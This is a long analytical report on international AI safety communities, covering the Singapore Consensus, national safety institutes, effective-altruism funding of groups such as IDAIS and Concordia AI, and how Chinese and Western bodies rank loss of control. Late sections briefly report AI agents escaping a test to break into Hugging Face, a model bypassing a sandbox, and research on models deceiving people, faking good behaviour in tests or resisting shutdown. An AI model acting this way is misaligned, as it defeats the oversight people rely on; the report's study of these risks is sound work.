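| Development | How can engineers build a system that does what people need? | Specifying the right behaviour, designing for it, and verifying the result |
| Assessment | How likely and how severe is a harm? | Tests of dangerous abilities; secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it |
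| Control | How can people keep a system within limits once it is in use? | Monitoring agents and stopping them when necessary; preparing society for failures |

The three areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if engineers treat it as part of the system, and to control if they add it to a finished system. Together the areas form what engineers call defence in depth, in which a later safeguard may catch what an earlier one missed.

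The Consensus concentrates on research that competitors would gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because any crash damages confidence in flying. The contributors think AI developers and rival countries have a similar interest in agreeing on risk thresholds and ways to verify safety claims. The Consensus leaves out AI policy, which made agreement easier. Unlike the IDAIS scientists, its contributors did not have to settle whether governments should make developers register models or stop training them.

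Singapore's government also has regional aims. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) write that researchers should consider Southeast Asian needs early, and that trustworthy AI "is not a luxury". Singapore chairs ASEAN's AI governance group, which has published guides for companies in the region. Singapore also organised a contest in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and other Asian countries attacked advanced models to see how the models handled local languages and values.

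The scientists met a second time in May 2026, again with IMDA staff among the organisers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had contributors from 13 countries. Chinese institutions had a bigger role than in 2025, with five of the 14 members of the new steering committee, counting the head of Concordia AI, up from two of the eight planners. Staff of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a mix found in few other documents on AI safety.

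The new edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report proposes ten principles for AI agents, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The report compares the approaches of governments, including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, to each principle.

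Agreeing on what to study is much easier for the participants than agreeing on what to forbid. The 2026 text acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research will not be enough unless they have stronger incentives to use it.

### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's AI Safety Institute researches evaluation methods and helps write standards, under the direction of the Cabinet Office and several ministries. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety to cover fairness, privacy, security and transparency as well as physical, psychological and economic harm.

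In September 2025 the institute released its main technical product, a free evaluation tool, along with the source code. Many companies had found the institute's written guidance hard to turn into tests, so the tool supplies questions and data they can adapt. The guidance lists ten aspects of safety, from controlling toxic output to explaining how a system reached an answer. Under "fairness and inclusion", a chatbot should avoid unfair discrimination and give answers that every user can easily understand, so confusing answers count as a safety shortcoming.

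About ten companies tried the tool and discussed how to improve it. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists their requests, including more test data for particular uses and for Japanese concerns such as public morality and age-related risks. It also warns against AI that is "safe but inconvenient", because users will abandon it and companies will lose money. The institute presents safety as a way to encourage AI use, much as Singapore does.

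South Korea's AI safety institute is part of ETRI, a state electronics research institute, and its staff contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Korean universities and companies study local fit. KoBBQ, a benchmark from the technical university KAIST and the company Naver, adapts an American test of social bias to Korean society. Translation alone would have missed much of the problem because stereotypes differ between countries, so the researchers removed questions that made little sense in Korea and added others, such as ones about prejudice against people from particular regions.

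India announced its AI Safety Institute, a network of existing bodies, in January 2025. A year later it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of the Indian summit's seven themes, and others included inclusion, science and economic growth.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, explained the government's view in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion" and to the readiness of institutions. He also called for fair access to data and computing power, and for responsible openness of AI models. Britain's AI minister said the organisers would showcase the report at the summit.

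In the same foreword, he also addressed the older concerns by endorsing tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments like those in AI companies' safety policies. But when a summit has seven themes, governments can report progress on AI without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

### African and Latin American groups

The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa led the white paper by Segun and colleagues. Its co-authors include researchers from Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology and an employee of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries.

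Segun and colleagues sort African risks into the categories of the first *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Their examples of malicious use include altered audio clips that worsened ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, and criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and steal money by mobile phone. They also discuss the risk of terrorists hijacking military AI, so their view of safety covers more than bias and access.

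Only 26.8 per cent of the African states in one assessment had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In August 2025 no African country had an AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues propose a single African institute, stronger protection for the people most exposed to economic harm, public education, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

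Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has begun to produce such tests. Its AfriGuard project has funding from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets that poorer regions lack, and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The team also used the project's data to train a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The model performs about as well as some rivals up to 30 times its size, so organisations without powerful computers could use it.

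AfriGuard also shows how difficult technological independence is. The researchers used xAI's Grok 3 to write the situations, requests and model answers, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Google's software then translated them, and people corrected the translations. Without American systems, the team would have needed far more time and money to make a dataset of this size.

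In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, led the development of Latam-GPT, an open language model trained on material from the region. CAF, a Latin American development bank, helped pay for it. The project is mainly meant to reduce dependence on foreign models that cover local history and culture poorly. Fundación Vía Libre, a digital rights group in Argentina, studies a more familiar safety problem, stereotypes in language models. Its tool EDIA helps people who cannot program look for them in Spanish-language models.

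African governments give safety less attention than these researchers do. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches and official statements. Every strategy heavily emphasized development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two countries, Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. Where governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or the dangers of more advanced AI.

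Iluobe and Selvan argue that Africans already suffer from disinformation and surveillance, and that dependence on foreign technology becomes harder to undo each year. They accept only part of the explanation that safety is a luxury, which governments will take up once people have electricity and clinics. They also suggest that technology companies influence which problems governments consider urgent.

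### Is this definition of safety too broad?

The word "unsafe" may no longer help a government set priorities if it can describe a poor translation, a foreign-owned data centre and a machine that nobody can switch off. Companies in Japan already have this difficulty. Members of the institute's task force said that competing ideas of AI safety made it hard to explain why and how companies should test their systems.

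A broad definition of safety can also lead to contradictory advice. Suppose a developer delays a powerful model for six months to check whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. The delay helps avoid a catastrophe, but it also makes poor countries wait longer for the model, which reduces safety if the definition includes early access for them.

Bengio and colleagues dealt with this by narrowing their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their first report had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They now leave those broader concerns to other bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations.

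Segun and colleagues warned against focusing too much on technical dangers. They argue that advanced AI may threaten everyone, but not equally, and that rules that ignore its social and economic effects will give the least protection to the people most exposed. Iluobe and Selvan try to keep a broad definition usable by separating "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, which governments can partly manage with domestic laws, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power or AI with harmful goals, which require international cooperation.

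These arguments work better for some parts of the definition than for others. Failures in local languages count as safety problems even on a narrow view. An attacker in London could use software to translate a dangerous request into Amharic and the answer back into English, so weak safeguards in Ethiopia's languages can endanger people in other countries too. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a safety problem when it exposes people to spying or lets someone abroad switch off a vital service, though not every imported system does this.

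Counting lack of access as a safety problem is the hardest part of this view to defend, because lack of access usually results from poverty, prices and infrastructure rather than from anything an AI system does. It may be deeply unfair, and governments can treat it as an urgent development problem without calling it a safety failure. Keeping the two apart would also make it harder for a company to present a hurried release as a safety measure.

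## Are these communities independent of effective altruism?

The demand for fair access to AI clearly has roots outside effective altruism. The fear of losing control of AI is harder to trace, because people in Beijing and Paris who share it have often read the same books and met the same scientists as people in Berkeley and Oxford. Chinese universities and state bodies have their own staff and money, but their work on catastrophic risk has borrowed important ideas from abroad. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and several of the newer European groups have taken large grants from donors close to effective altruism.

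### What Chinese scientists borrowed

In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, wrote an article with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to summarize ways to align such a system, and also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They acknowledged that AGI safety got little attention in China and recommended studying the discussion abroad. That year Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment.

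This is direct evidence of borrowing, and Huang is influential. He has headed the Beijing Academy, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists him, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua among the Chinese scientists who speak out most about safety.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said at an effective-altruist conference in 2019 that three things had "a meaningful influence on Chinese thinkers": Bostrom's book, the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at a meeting in California. Only part of this influence came from effective altruism. Hawking did not belong to the movement, and a reader can accept Bostrom's argument that a very intelligent machine would be hard to control without accepting that future lives should dominate our choices today.

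Chinese researchers also had their own technical route into AI safety. Tse described a contest on adversarial images, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a computer misidentifies them. A Tsinghua team won both the attack and the defence tracks. People with those skills could go on to attack and defend chatbots without reading any philosophy. In early 2022 many Chinese safety researchers were still working on robustness and interpretability, and few on how to give a system the right goals, the question that most interested Bostrom's readers. But Google had organised the contest, so this tradition was international too, and a Chinese group could be independent of effective altruism while still having ties to the West.

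### Who runs and pays for the International Dialogues

IDAIS has the best-documented links to effective altruism. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the American safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then co-founded its organiser, the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI became the Forum's fiscal sponsor in 2023. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in donations for a project without charitable status. The Forum has since become independent, but *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board in a personal capacity.

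Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund lists grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and more than $5 million to FAR.AI since 2022. A third donor, the Packard Foundation, comes from the Hewlett-Packard fortune and has no special connection with effective altruism. It lists its latest grant to the SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute under democracy, rights and governance.

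| Donor | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Before the 2025 change of name | The Forum's work on AI policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $580,000 | 2024 | General support for the Forum, paid through FAR.AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | 2024 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

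These grants total about $2.7 million, about 83 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Donors earmarked only $950,000 for the dialogues themselves, almost half of it from Packard. The $2.7 million excludes any contributions from local partners. IDAIS names Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as the Forum's partner for the 2025 meeting in Shanghai.

The Western founders have ties to the same donors. In 2024 Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, for a programme on safe AI. Between 2021 and 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.2 million for work at or with Russell's centre in Berkeley.

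The Chinese founders did not owe their standing to these grants. Yao had won the Turing Award and Zhang Ya-Qin had been president of Baidu long before the first dialogue. Donors can decide whether a meeting takes place much more easily than they can decide what people this prominent will sign. Without American donors, the founders might have met their Western colleagues less often, but they would still have had the attention of Chinese officials.

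The organisers may have more influence than the donors, since they help to choose the subject and the guests. If the Forum's staff wrote most of a statement before the scientists arrived, IDAIS would look more like a Western project that Chinese scientists had signed. Early drafts would show who wrote the statement better than the accounts do. For now, IDAIS is best described as a joint project between Chinese and Western scientists who had built their reputations elsewhere, with an organiser that has relied mainly on funding from sources close to effective altruism.

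### Concordia AI

Tse, who founded Concordia AI, is the clearest personal link between effective altruism and China's AI safety community. When he gave his 2019 talk, he was a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He suggested that laboratories in different countries work together on the topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and proposed calling a reckless race to build AI "the Bostrom Trap".

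Brian Tse was still an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2025, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore government conference. GovAI began inside Bostrom's institute and has received $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in a single grant. Tse also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised AI authors on publishing in China, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

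His organisation, Concordia AI, did similar work in its early years, translating English writing on alignment and running a lecture series for Chinese audiences with speakers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, two prominent Western alignment researchers. In June 2023 it co-hosted a forum at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, Yao and Huang spoke. Concordia AI therefore helped bring Western ideas to China, though many of the people it invited were not effective altruists.

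Parts of Tse's career have little to do with the movement. He studied at Tsinghua, worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and co-edited a book on AI governance for a Chinese university press. His conference talk and affiliation show that he knows the movement well, but not that it directs his organisation.

In 2023 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* described the group as an independent social enterprise with no affiliation to, or funding from, any government or political group. That statement does not cover private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has listed no grants to Concordia AI or to any Chinese university since 2021. It has been interested in China, since it recommended about $2.4 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab in the same period. Other donors may have paid for Concordia AI's work, and only a list of its funders would show whether any have ties to effective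 altruism.

### European groups

Funding is easier to trace in Europe. The table shows the total grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended since 2021 for each of six European organisations, excluding supplementary amounts that the fund lists separately.

| Organisation | Main work | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | International governance of AI | 2022, 2024, 2025, 2026 | $1,288,000 |
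| The Future Society | AI policy | 2022 to 2026 | $1,212,000 |
| SaferAI | Company ratings and technical standards | 2022, 2024, 2025 | $509,000 |
| CeSIA | Research, teaching and campaigning | 2024, 2026 | $193,000 |
| AI Forensics | Investigations of online platforms | 2023 | $178,000 |
| European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | Civil liberties | 2026 | $142,000 |

Several donors give through the fund. Of The Future Society's total, $570,000 came from Tallinn, $365,000 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and $277,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a similar mix of funders. Its *our funding* page lists Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, as well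 as ARIA, a British government research agency.

A grant does not necessarily mean that the recipient shares effective altruism's priorities. AI Forensics and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in the last two rows of the table, belong to the rights tradition, which often criticizes those priorities. Tallinn has also given $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and $75,000 to FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The Future Society was eight years old when it received the earliest grant in the table, so the grants helped it grow but did not create it.

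Most rights groups have other sources of funding. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the European AI & Society Fund pools money from 17 foundations and supported 60 organisations in 27 countries that year, more than half of them social or environmental justice groups. The fund's *Our impact in 2024* quotes two of its partners, Fondation de France and an initiative of the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder. Europe therefore has two fairly separate pools of private money, one mainly for work on rights and one mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

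Tallinn's fund has also recommended $774,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub and $490,000 for the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya. Neither group is typical of its region. Singapore's government organised the research consensus there with its own officials, and African-language tests such as AfriGuard depend more on Google than on effective altruists.

### Why effective altruism spread little in China

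In China, unlike in the United States and Britain, AI safety research grew quickly while effective altruism remained tiny. This is a good reason to doubt that safety research depends on effective altruism.

The best-known explanation is Chinese culture. *AI Safety in China*, a pseudonymous 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Concordia AI's newsletter, calls effective altruism a "toxic brand" there. The writer, who identifies as Chinese, thinks people distrust the idea of altruism itself and find talk of saving the world childish. The writer advises dropping the movement's name and paying researchers well, because colleagues who aren't worried about the danger would still change jobs for a good salary.

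Some readers agreed, including one who suggested that many Chinese families remember being cheated by people who claimed to be morally superior. Others disagreed, and one blamed the language barrier for almost all of the difference between China and the West. A reader replying to an earlier post by the same writer complained that it contained almost no evidence. Another, who had left China in 2015, knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good. This reader had also given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views.

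These are all opinions of people who chose to write on an English-language forum. The post was too pessimistic in saying that AI safety hardly exists in China outside a small community of foreigners, and that fewer than ten people work on technical alignment. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University began releasing software for safer training that May, as Concordia AI reported a few months later. The writer seems to have looked for safety researchers among effective altruists and missed the ones in computer science departments.

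A more convincing explanation is that the movement recruits through campus groups, which Chinese universities control closely. In September 2022 a student at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, started an eight-week course based on the movement's standard introduction, but left the movement's vocabulary out of the advertisements. Eleven of the twelve participants in one term would have recommended the course, and about four took or tried out a pledge to give money away. But the committee that oversees student clubs was slow to approve the group, partly because of its connection to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the organiser eventually stopped.

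One group at a university with many foreign students is weak evidence about China as a whole. Still, the students liked the ideas, and the obstacle was getting permission. That obstacle would hardly have slowed safety research, because a professor who studies reward hacking doesn't need a student committee's approval.

### Import or independent origin?

The argument that Chinese researchers imported their ideas about AI safety rests mainly on dates and vocabulary. Chinese scientists cited Bostrom in 2021, and two years later the Peking survey used terms such as "corrigibility" that Western alignment researchers had coined. Public concern in China grew after Chinese academics signed the 2023 extinction statement and their government attended the Bletchley summit. If Chinese researchers had worked on the problem independently, they would probably have divided it up differently and used other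 terms.

One argument that these communities arose independently is that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to want AI under control. Fu Ying was working on principles for controllable AI in 2019, and Zeng Yi draws his argument about machine morality from Wang Yangming. The most prominent advocates did not get their posts from foreign donors. People who study the same systems are also likely to find the same faults on their own.

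Singer and colleagues partly support each account. They write of ideas "organically developing" among Chinese scientists before those scientists joined an international movement. They also treat CnAISDA as an example of foreign ideas spreading into another political system and taking a local form. Their research drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. According to IAPS's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, one of them, Oliver Guest, works at IAPS, an American think tank that also receives grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone in his position might notice his own field's influence more readily than a Chinese historian would.

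The import account explains where Chinese researchers got many of their concepts, but the independent-origin account better explains why the state listens to them and why their work doesn't depend on how effective altruism fares. The evidence that they imported technical problems is much stronger than the evidence that they imported the movement's reasoning, including its ranking of causes and its concern for future generations.

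Better evidence could change this judgement. A developed argument about losing control of AI in Chinese-language papers from before 2014, when *Superintelligence* appeared, would be strong evidence that the concern was not imported. Citations in Chinese papers would be better evidence of influence than those in English ones, because researchers who want to publish abroad have a reason to cite work that foreign reviewers know. Interviews with researchers in Beijing and Shanghai could establish what first made them worry about AI. The best test for IDAIS and the European groups would be whether their work continued unchanged after donors close to the movement withdrew.

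On present evidence, the main groups have these links to effective altruism.

| Group | Ideas | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese university groups | Some: Bostrom and Western alignment terms, alongside machine learning and Chinese philosophy | Few: mostly established academics | None on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list since 2021 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Indirect: red lines from IDAIS | Few: state-employed scientists | None known: the state backs it |
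| Chinese policy scholars and CnAISDA | Indirect: international summits and statements | Few: professors and former officials | None known: members are existing institutions |
| Concordia AI | Strong: early translations and lectures | Strong: its founder's Oxford and GovAI affiliations | Unknown: private donors not named in its 2023 statement |
| IDAIS | Some: shared concern about extreme risk | Mixed: an organiser that began at FAR.AI, scientists with their own standing | Strong: about 83% of the grants listed above |
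| European certification and rights groups | Weak: engineering and human rights law | Few: engineers, lawyers and campaigners | Weak: mostly EU and foundation money |
| European groups concerned with catastrophe | Strong: priorities close to the American and British field | Some: joint campaigns with Russell's centre | Strong for several, including The Future Society and SaferAI |
| Groups elsewhere in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Weak: access, language and local harms | Few: officials and local researchers | Weak, except for groups such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub and ILINA |

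## Do they rank risks and choose problems differently?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks that communities with different origins have largely ended up working on the same problems. In September 2026 he said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Standard. The evidence mostly supports his view of researchers, but the tests that regulators and companies run differ much more.

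### Counting papers

The largest count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify safety papers in a large collection of academic articles. ETO credits a paper to a country if at least one author works there, so a paper with authors in Beijing and Boston counts for both China and the United States. ETO's *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024.

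| Country | Safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety papers | Share of highly cited safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

China is a clear second. Tsinghua University published 588 of these papers, behind only Carnegie Mellon's 646, and it leads the world in highly cited ones.

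Chinese researchers seem to choose safety less often than American researchers do. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 31 per cent of highly cited papers on all AI subjects had Chinese authors and 36 per cent had American ones. For safety papers alone, the Chinese share was 20 per cent and the American share 58 per cent (ETO, *The state of global AI safety research*). The Chinese authors worked more on robotics and computer vision. But safety was a minor subject everywhere, making up about 2 per cent of AI papers between 2018 and 2023 (ETO, *Still a drop in the bucket*).

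These figures are better for comparing countries within one edition than for following a trend. The American share of highly cited safety papers was 58 per cent in one edition, 44 in the next and 30 in the latest, but the real share probably did not fall that fast. In the middle edition, roughly 13,500 of about 45,000 papers (30 per cent) had American authors. The latest edition has fewer American papers, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year for the field, so ETO's data or methods must have changed. All the editions leave out papers published only in Chinese, so they probably understate China's output.

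The definition of safety matters even more, because it can make China look like either a giant of AI safety or a beginner. ETO deliberately uses a very broad definition, and its Chinese total is about 94 papers a month. Concordia AI, which counts only work relevant to frontier AI, found nearly 15 a month in early 2024. ETO's definition could easily include a paper on helping a self-driving car recognise a dirty stop sign, which Concordia's would exclude.

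On the narrow definition, China has been catching up. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode based on a two-week visit, uses Concordia AI's database to put Chinese output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. The host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred, which is too rough an estimate to give a ratio.

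The same episode has better evidence about which subjects Chinese researchers study. Concordia AI had found little Chinese work on how large models work internally in 2024, but the host describes several recent papers, including *SafeSeek*, which looks for the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour. Other Chinese teams study whether models fake good behaviour in tests and how models deceive people, and both lines of work have close Western counterparts. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, researchers named METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as inspirations. The host chose papers that resembled Western ones, so his list can't show how much Chinese work has no Western counterpart.

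He also looked for a distinctively Chinese approach to alignment and mostly failed to find one. The researchers he met wanted systems that follow clear rules and can be corrected. Nobody was trying to give AI a character drawn from Confucian thought, and one professor explained that his generation were all engineers who had never studied philosophy. Zeng Yi, who draws on Wang Yangming, is therefore unusual in China as well as abroad.

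### Asking researchers, students and the public

Surveys measure beliefs more directly, but there are few good ones on China. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia AI's 2023 announcement of its first overview of the field, criticized polls of the Chinese public as outdated, small and often imprecisely worded. In one of them, both the public and AI scholars saw existential risks in AGI but still wanted people to develop it, and they seem to have thought the risks were controllable.

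In 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed about a thousand students at Tsinghua and Peking University, with similar results (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*). Most students expected AI to do more good than harm, and they ranked it last among several possible threats to human existence, but they strongly supported government regulation. These students may go on to run laboratories and ministries, but their answers are weak evidence of what other people in China think, including safety researchers at the same universities.

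The best-known regional comparison of AI researchers is about when they expect powerful AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 (21 per cent) replied. Asian respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years, while North Americans gave 74 years. Yet Asia did not have the larger safety movement, which suggests that expecting powerful AI soon is not enough to make people worry about it. The survey predates today's chatbots, however.

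The gap is widest in polls of the general public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans and 36 per cent of the Dutch. Ipsos polls people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Even a gap this large is weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk, because someone can find a translation app useful and still fear a system that nobody can switch off.

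### How CAICT ranks loss of control

Official rankings are a better indication of what an institution will do. In November 2025 the state think tank CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results as follows:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms from current systems (no examples given) | High | High | Already in use | High |
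| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT's researchers accept that loss of control could be the worst outcome on the list, but they rank it below a leak of customer records because they think it is unlikely to happen soon. They recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

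CAICT has not explained how it combines the three variables, and two analysts who agree on every fact about AI could rank the risks in opposite orders if they use different methods. Suppose one analyst scores each variable from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. Loss of control might get 5 for severity and 1 for each of the others, for a product of 5. A data leak with scores of 2, 4 and 4 would get 32. An effective altruist would more likely multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake. By that method, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 800,000 deaths, and loss of control would rank far above the leak.

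The maturity variable also lowers the ranking of distant risks a second time, because a technology that does not exist yet is unlikely to cause harm soon and so already scores low on likelihood. This may be sensible for a planner with a limited budget, since nobody can test a system before it is built. But it works badly for a danger that could arrive quickly and leave no time to prepare.

In China, specialists in catastrophic risk rank loss of control much higher than CAICT does, and Western specialists differ from their governments in a similar way. In the same month, about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University published a report through the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They asked countries to agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and to plan how to halt dangerous experiments and deployments.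 Official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

The ranking is almost a year old, and its main premise has weakened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a model away from real systems) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither incident involved AGI, but both would raise the likelihood and maturity scores if CAICT applied its method again. CAICT had already added loss of control and deception to its benchmark in February.

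### One risk in five documents

Part of the disagreement over ranking comes from the phrase "loss of control", which has several definitions. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reviewed them and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An agent that deletes a file it was supposed to keep would be near the mild end, and a system that nobody can ever bring back under control would be at the severe end.

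CAICT's low ranking applies to severe forms of loss of control. China's May 2026 policy on agents, which warns of "operational loss of control", is mostly about milder forms. An official can therefore describe loss of control as urgent in one document and remote in another without having changed their mind.

Earlier sections introduced four of the documents compared below. The American example is the safety framework of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced its third version, which extends safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The company revised the framework again in April 2026.

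| Document | What loss of control means | Where it ranks | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | A model tends to undermine human control | One of four sources of risk, with several tests of its own | Testers place the model in a zone; the developer suspends work on a red one |
| TC260's version 3.0 | AI improves itself beyond human prediction and control | One of five governing principles, with innovation as the overall priority | Agents get limited permissions, and people approve high-risk actions |
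| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | One of four risks that signatories must assess | The developer tests the model and justifies its risk limits to the AI Office |
| IDAIS London statement | A later danger, for which AI-assisted cyberattacks are a warning | The closing paragraph, after attacks by criminals and terrorists | Agreed thresholds trigger tests and delay release |
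| Google DeepMind's framework | A misaligned model evades or resists human control | Part of a risk area that also covers automated AI research | The company tests for critical capabilities and decides how to respond |

The five groups of authors fear much the same thing. All would count a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown as an example, and all recommend some mix of testing and limits. They disagree more about how soon it could happen and who should decide what to do.

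The length of each section in TC260's text is a rough guide to what the committee expects companies to do. According to the contents page of the English version, the appendix on managing agents takes up about 14 pages, and the one on the principles of trustworthy AI about three. The opening warning about self-improving AI is much more dramatic, but an engineer could carry out the instructions in the agent appendix this year.

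The order in which a document lists risks can mislead readers about its signatories' priorities. The London statement's signatories put attackers first because of timing, but most of the founders had spent years warning about loss of control. If an analyst ranked the five documents by how early each one mentions loss of control, IDAIS would look like the group that cares least about it.

Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the five in which the same organisation writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an independent analysis, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The Code also leaves much to the developer, but a regulator can ask for the developer's reasoning.

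### Different words and different work

Some apparent differences are only differences in terminology. The Shanghai laboratory's "uncontrolled AI R&D", for example, referred to misalignment, not faster research. In April, Google DeepMind merged its categories for misalignment and AI research, so the Chinese and American vocabularies are now closer. There is a good reason to consider misalignment and AI research together, since a model that does most of a laboratory's research is also well placed to sabotage it.

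CAICT researchers noted in November 2025 that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". Western testers read a model's reasoning in much the same way, but they are usually looking for signs of deception.

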